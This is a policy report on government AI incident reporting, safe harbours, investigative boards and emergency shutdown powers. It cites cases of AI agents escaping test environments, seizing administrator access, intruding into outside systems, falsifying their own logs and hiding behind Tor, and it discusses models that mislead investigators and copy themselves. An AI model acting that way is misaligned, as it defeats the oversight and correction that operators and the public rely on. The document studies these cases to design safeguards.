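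Australia requires more of its agencies on AI incidents than the United States does. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires agencies to give both staff and the public a way to report AI safety concerns. Agencies must also have a clear process for dealing with incidents, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the repair. Under such a rule, someone like Taylor would at least have had a designated place to send her examples, and a senior person would have been responsible for the answer.

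The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Appendix A* follows the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm. *Appendix A* covers only AI that an Australian agency uses or directs, so it excludes the Medicare portal intrusion, where the agent was OpenAI's. Agencies may add other circumstances, and it would be sensible to include near misses. They do not have to tell the DTA about incidents, so two departments using the same faulty tool could each repair their own copy without warning the other.

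This policy would probably not cover Robodebt either. The DTA uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which a system "infers" how to produce its outputs, and lists a separate guide for automated decisions. To prevent another Robodebt, a government will therefore need a rule based on what a system decides about people, whatever technology it uses.

### Whether agencies follow the rules

The American deadline passed in April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on inquiries to 28 agencies. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said it had the proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and the independent review had not happened. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services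 had neither replied nor posted updates. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

The Energy Department moved two Copilot tools at a national laboratory out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since searching old documents rarely decides anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes every safeguard at once, while a waiver removes only the safeguards it names and must be renewed each year. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, and the only active one it describes was for a tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

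The VA reported that it had complied. Its inventory had entries on all the required safeguards for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it had withdrawn or moved back four others. But this did not address the inspector general's criticism of VA GPT and Copilot Chat, because the department had never classified them as high-impact and so did not include them in the count.

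The inventories can be late. The Small Business Administration first published one in March 2026, although a 2022 law required one every year, according to FedScoop's account of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Agencies also have more to list. GAO found in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

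It is too early to judge Australia's new incident procedures, because agencies have until 15 December 2026 to set them up. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets a later deadline of 30 April 2027 for existing uses of AI that have not yet been assessed. Johnson (2026) reported in February that many agencies were not properly complying with an earlier requirement to publish statements about their use of AI, and that the government had scrapped a promised AI advisory body.

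The Department of Social Services, which received the 2014 advice on averaging, expanded its statement that month. According to the *Department of Social Services* page on APS AI Tracker, a website that uses an AI model to summarise such changes, the department appointed a chief AI officer and promised human checks on all AI outputs. Most of the policy's requirements were still "in development" at the department, with due dates as late as December.

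Auditors have found that agencies often use AI before they can oversee it. Mallesons' *AI governance in government*, citing the national auditor, reports that of 56 federal bodies that used AI in 2023–24, 36 had policies for governing it and only 15 had policies for checking that it worked properly. IDM's *ATO's AI Governance Falls Short, Audit Reveals* reports that the tax office, whose income data Robodebt used, did not expect to have agency-wide monitoring of its AI models until December 2026.

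State governments have similar trouble. In August 2026 the New South Wales auditor examined technology governance at ten large agencies with significant AI use. Only five had a formal AI strategy and four kept a record of the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. An agency without a full list cannot quickly tell whether it uses a product that has just failed elsewhere.

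Registers and assessments also go out of date. In a speech in July, Poole (2026), of the DTA, said that a single check before deployment "will not be enough", and that the committees overseeing agencies' risks need a live view of which AI is in use and who is responsible for it. The VA's Copilot Chat, for example, could not search the web when inspectors began their review, but before they published the final report, VHA told them that it could. A test from the previous autumn would not have covered web search.

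## Proposals for better reporting, investigation and emergency response

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published its brief on incident reporting on 18 September 2026, six days before Australians learned of the Medicare intrusion. GovAI was writing about the rules in American states and the EU, but its seven recommendations address problems that came up in many of the cases:

| GovAI's recommendation | An event it might have changed |
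|---|---|
| 1. Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a package service in May and June, and no law made them tell anyone |
| 2. Cover training, testing and internal use | Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's rules reach a model in testing |
| 3. Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what METR could examine |
| 4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose |
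| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could find the false murder tip only because it had kept the transcripts |
| 6. Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Services Australia what it knew |
| 7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI repaired the package service in July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day |

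None of the seven deals with emergencies, when a government may have to stop a system within hours. Other researchers have proposed plans for those.

### Near misses, and incidents before release

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. Similarly, an AI company that repairs a leaky test environment without telling its competitors leaves them unaware of a problem they may share.

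Proposals for reporting AI incidents have widened to cover more of the stages at which incidents happen. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a mandatory regime for models after deployment. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 began in a test, and GovAI wants reporting rules to cover training, testing and internal use too. The Medicare intrusion and the visa applications, which became public after GovAI's brief, strengthen its case because they also began in training or tests.

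Near-miss reports could overwhelm a small office. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Suppose a state receives ten reports of harm and 3,000 reports of near misses a year. If an official needs three hours to read and check each near-miss report, the work will occupy about five people full-time, and an important report may wait in the queue for weeks.

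Developers need not report every event to the government. In nuclear power, national offices filter reports and pass on to the International Atomic Energy Agency only those with wider lessons. Similarly, an AI developer could log all its near misses, send the regulator a quarterly count of each type, and report only a few defined types immediately. Those might include an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test environment or taking administrator control of a system, both of which happened at OpenAI before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The regulator could ask for the records behind any count that looked odd.

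The definitions would have to be precise. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. Precise wording can help. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that stopped exempting breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key.

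A law can define a reportable event by its outcome, by what the system did or by the procedure someone broke. Wei and Heim leave open which approach suits AI. Defining near misses by outcome can hardly work, since no harm has occurred, so lawmakers will have to describe behaviour.

AI models could do some of the sorting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared models' classifications of incidents with people's. On three of five scales, including the severity of harm, several models were at least as consistent with human classifiers as the humans were with each other. The models did much worse on the EU AI Act's risk levels until the researchers refined the instructions. This was a small pilot. A model that reads reports one at a time will miss cumulative harm, as an official does, but it could still put 3,000 reports in a sensible order.

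A more serious gap is that rules for frontier developers miss incidents those developers cannot see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Such a worm would not appear in any frontier company's logs. Matias and Zhang propose extending reporting to the companies that build on and deploy models, and judging risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than by the computing power used to train its model.

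That reporting duty would cover thousands of small firms, many of which have no one to write reports. But these firms may be the first to hear about problems. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. A lighter duty to pass serious complaints to the model's developer and the regulator would probably be enough for most of these firms.

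### Tracing agents and keeping records

Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own. To shorten that gap, developers could attach a digital signature to their agents' web traffic so that it can be traced to them. However, an agent that is already breaking rules may avoid being identified, as AISI's agent did when it used Tor.

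Developers could keep their own record of every outside connection their agents make. A victim would send the times and addresses of an attack to a central desk, which would ask each developer to search its records for a match, without needing the agent's cooperation. These records would not identify someone running a downloaded model on a private computer, but they would have covered most of the agent incidents of 2026.

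Those searches depend on the records companies keep. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep less documentation, so a wider duty to report could leave investigators with less evidence. A rule requiring companies to preserve records would prevent this. It should cover the agent's instructions, written reasoning, actions and network traffic, as well as the exact version of the model, which investigators need to replay an incident.

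The copies also need to be stored where the agents cannot edit them, because OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of their own records. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance already calls for tamper-resistant logs. Storage is expensive, and customers' conversations raise privacy problems that internal tests mostly do not, so lawmakers could reasonably set a long retention period for tests and a shorter one for ordinary use.

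### Safe harbours

The aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA protects people who report, but less broadly than its reputation suggests. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies a thousand feet too low:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened.
2. NASA's analysts read it and call the pilot if anything is unclear. They then return a date-stamped slip with the pilot's name on it and remove identifying details from the report.
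3. The anonymous account goes into a public database. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.
4. The FAA may still discover the error from radar and record a violation. The pilot then produces the slip, and the FAA waives the fine or the suspension of the pilot's licence.

The waiver applies only if the pilot files the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, the mistake was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and events that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, with the names attached. Even with these limits, the system has received an average of more than 40,000 reports a year.

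A safe harbour copied from the aviation rules would not let a company injure someone, file a report and escape the consequences, which is what opponents worry about. Accidents do not qualify, and the regulator can still act on evidence from elsewhere. The rules would also reward prompt reporting. If companies had ten days from discovery to report, Anthropic could have met the deadline for the false murder tip, which it reported to the police after nine days, but OpenAI would have missed it for the Medicare intrusion, which it took at least 29 days to report.

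NASA's system mainly protects individuals, but AI incident reports normally come from companies. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines is a closer model. The FAA does not fine an airline that reports a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. A similar programme for AI developers would combine GovAI's sixth and seventh recommendations, since a developer would keep its protection only if it carried out the fix.

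In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed through the same programme that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the planes keep flying for days, although the rules required the airline to ground them at once. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine. Wei and Heim worry that a close relationship between regulator and industry could make an AI regulator too accommodating as well. They also find that few systems in other industries manage to both encourage learning and punish wrongdoing, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

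Waiving fines may not make AI companies much more candid, because lawsuits can cost them far more. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while British Columbia and the families from Tumbler Ridge could win much more. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, Trump's task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, but federal agencies cannot waive a victim's claim or a state's fine.

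Keeping all evidence from victims would be unfair, since families like those in Tumbler Ridge depend on a company's internal messages to prove what it knew. American accident law offers a reasonable compromise, in which courts may not use the transport safety board's official report in a lawsuit for damages but can use the facts its investigators collect. An AI law could likewise keep the incident report out of court and leave the logs and messages available. Companies would still have some reason to be guarded, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot makes sense. Officials could check whether reports came earlier and with more detail after the change.

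### Independent investigation

A report tells the government what the developer has found, and somebody may still need to check it. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed an investigative safety board for AI more than two years before the Hugging Face breach. The United States has tried two rather different kinds of board:

| | National Transportation Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board |
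|---|---|---|
| Origin | An act of Congress | A presidential order of 2021 |
| Members | Five full-time members with fixed terms, whom the Senate confirms | Part-time members from government and industry |
| Access to evidence | It can demand documents and testimony, enter sites and take wreckage | It relied on cooperation |
| Power to order changes | None | None |
| Status | Operating since 1967 | The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 |

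In 2024 the cyber board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a breach in which Chinese hackers read American officials' email, and it criticised the company's security culture. But the board relied on Microsoft's cooperation, which it had no power to compel, and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. The department dismissed all the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone companies, and they never published their findings. A board that the government can dismiss during an inquiry is a weak model for investigating politically powerful AI companies.

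Neither board could punish anyone or order changes, and Wei and Heim think this has helped the transport board win cooperation. Its "party system" lets airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers, but not lawyers, to an investigation, and the board writes the conclusions. In the Hugging Face case, a board like this could have used OpenAI's engineers to interpret the logs and still insisted on seeing the warnings from May, which METR could not examine.

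Transport investigations often take more than a year. If an AI investigation took that long, the company may have retired the model by the time it ended. But the transport board usually publishes preliminary facts within weeks and can issue urgent recommendations before it has finished. An AI board would need to do the same, and would need the power to make a developer preserve a model after withdrawing it. It should also choose its own cases, because a developer or minister deciding which incidents were "sufficiently serious", as GovAI puts it, might exclude the most embarrassing ones.

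Evidence from an AI incident may be less reliable than physical wreckage. Matias and Zhang warn that some training rewards models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 attack support this concern. Investigators should therefore rely more on logs and repeated simulations than on a model's explanation of its own behaviour. They would need staff who can run such simulations, and few governments have many people with that skill.

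### One receiving body, or several

In American cybersecurity, agencies have written their own incident reporting rules, and some duplicate each other. Wei and Heim cite a federal count of at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 agencies. A company under attack may have to describe the same event several times in different terms, and officials then struggle to combine the answers. State AI laws are adding more reporting requirements.

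A single entry point could spare the company this work without merging the agencies. Suppose a developer finds that its agent has copied bookings from a clinic. It fills in one form, and each answer determines who gets a copy:

- If the agent may still be running, a duty officer telephones someone with the power to stop it.
- If it entered an outside system, the cyber agency contacts the owner.
- If it saw personal information, the privacy authority gets the report.
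- If patients may miss treatment, the health department does.
- If other customers use the same version, the AI office looks for similar incidents.

Every agency that receives an incident report would see the same case number and the names of the other recipients. One of them would have to accept the lead within a set time, such as an hour, because otherwise each might wait for another to act. The EU's proposed entry point would work roughly like this for reports required by several laws, but not for those required by the AI Act.

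Specialists may prefer reporting channels run by people who understand their work, and closing those channels could lose reports. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, one FAA system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff made 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. This favours keeping several reporting channels that feed one shared database. The central office could store only the forms and leave the detailed logs with the agencies that need them, so that a breach would expose less.

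Developers want simpler rules too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks", though harmonising could mean adopting either the clearest rule or the weakest. Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that governments confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In slides on the NIST website, it warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for a response. That warning is fair, since Services Australia had a report and did little with it for days.

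The Forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That argument is weaker, because a company can send a short notice first and report the causes later, as the EU and China already allow.

### Shared formats and severity scales

A common form makes reports easier to route and compare. The OECD's 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected, the AI system and its task, but they are less suited to reporting an agent that escaped without hurting anyone.

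Nuclear regulators rate events from one to seven on the International Nuclear Event Scale, and an event can reach three without any release of radiation if enough of a plant's safeguards failed. An AI scale could have one score for harm and another for loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would score fairly low for harm and high for loss of control. The false murder tip would score low on both, and a chatbot that encouraged many users to self-harm could score high for harm alone.

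Companies would have an incentive to choose low scores. Asking for countable facts would limit this: how many outside systems the agent entered, how long it ran before anyone noticed, how many safeguards it got past, and whether staff could stop it on the first attempt. An official could then work out the score or check the company's. Harm that builds up gradually would need to be counted separately, over weeks or months.

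### Emergency plans

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) consider a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible, whom it should consult and what legal powers could stop the model. They argue that a government can answer such questions without knowing how likely the event is. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk for years but then faced Covid-19, and its plans had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

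One method compares 65 government capabilities, such as shutting down a deployed model, with a wide range of scenarios. A pilot covered only 13 of the capabilities, with at most two raters for each, and its results are provisional. Existing institutions seemed able to handle parts of an AI-enabled cyberattack or biological attack, but much less of a loss of control over an AI system. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under almost every strategy, which suggests that governments could start with these while they debate the rest.

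#### What officials did in exercises

In each of three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks. The criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had backed. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They depended on the developer's account of the model, and acting against the company meant admitting the government's own mistake. In the second round, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

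In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a scenario four times with American participants playing the president's senior security advisers. A huge cyberattack began with no known source, and about a week later in the game, intelligence officials traced it to AI agents that nobody controlled. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. They also wanted a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down, but said the United States had neither worked one out nor built the means to carry it out.

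RAND, the research organisation that ran these exercises, had held 52 sessions across nine scenarios by the time Girven described the programme. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten of RAND's exercises, in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. Such exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, and their designers choose which problems the players face. But officials in both the European and the American exercises struggled to get reliable information about the AI system, as officials did in the real cases.

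Outsiders could learn little from the first American government exercise on an AI attack. It brought together more than 50 experts for four hours in June 2024, but CISA did not disclose what they had simulated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI executives have also been preparing for the aftermath of a major incident. Companies and governments should practise together at least some of the time, because the government will need logs that the company holds.

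#### Who can stop a system, and when

An emergency power needs a trigger that officials can apply before they know the full damage, because waiting for confirmed harm could leave no time to intervene. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes immediate escalation when an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, when a model's weights leave the developer's control, or when the developer loses control of the system.

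The right response depends partly on whether the system is working against its operators. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as trading agents setting each other off, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A system that resists control may adapt, so officials would need to authorise stronger measures step by step. They would also have to remove every hidden copy before reconnecting anything, or the incident could start again.

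The two ideas could fit together in a law like this:

| Trigger | Who decides | What they can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment | The developer's automatic system | Pause the agent and related runs | Staff must find the cause before restarting |
| The developer cannot quickly prove that it has stopped every copy | A regulator's duty officer | Order the developer and its cloud providers to shut the model down | The order expires after 72 hours unless a court renews it |
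| Copies are disrupting essential services | The head of government, on technical advice | Disconnect data centres or parts of a network | The legislature must approve any extension |

These numbers and offices are illustrative, and each country would have to adapt them to its constitution. The second row resembles the shutdown power that California is considering. The automatic pause is the easiest to defend, because the developer loses some hours of computing and officials do not have to understand the incident first.

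The higher steps could do serious damage by mistake. A regulator might turn off a model that a hospital relies on, and Gruetzemacher warns that cutting power or networks could endanger lives. A minister might use these steps against a company for political reasons. Short expiry dates on orders, written reasons and a quick appeal would reduce these risks, and compensation for mistaken orders might make companies less inclined to resist. Essential services need a way to work without the model. Officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the harm will be manageable.

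An order also works only if someone can carry it out. A British regulator cannot turn off servers in California, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Governments could agree in advance to act on each other's urgent requests and name officials who can answer them at night. For downloaded models, they would instead have to protect likely targets and block the servers running the models, as they do with ordinary malicious software.

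*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's readiness partly by whether it has held AI emergency exercises since 2024, has an emergency plan that covers AI, and has clear arrangements between agencies. A country could meet all three criteria without trying to stop a model. A more useful exercise would start with an unexpected email to a public inbox late on a Friday and end when a developer had proved to an official that every copy of the model was off.
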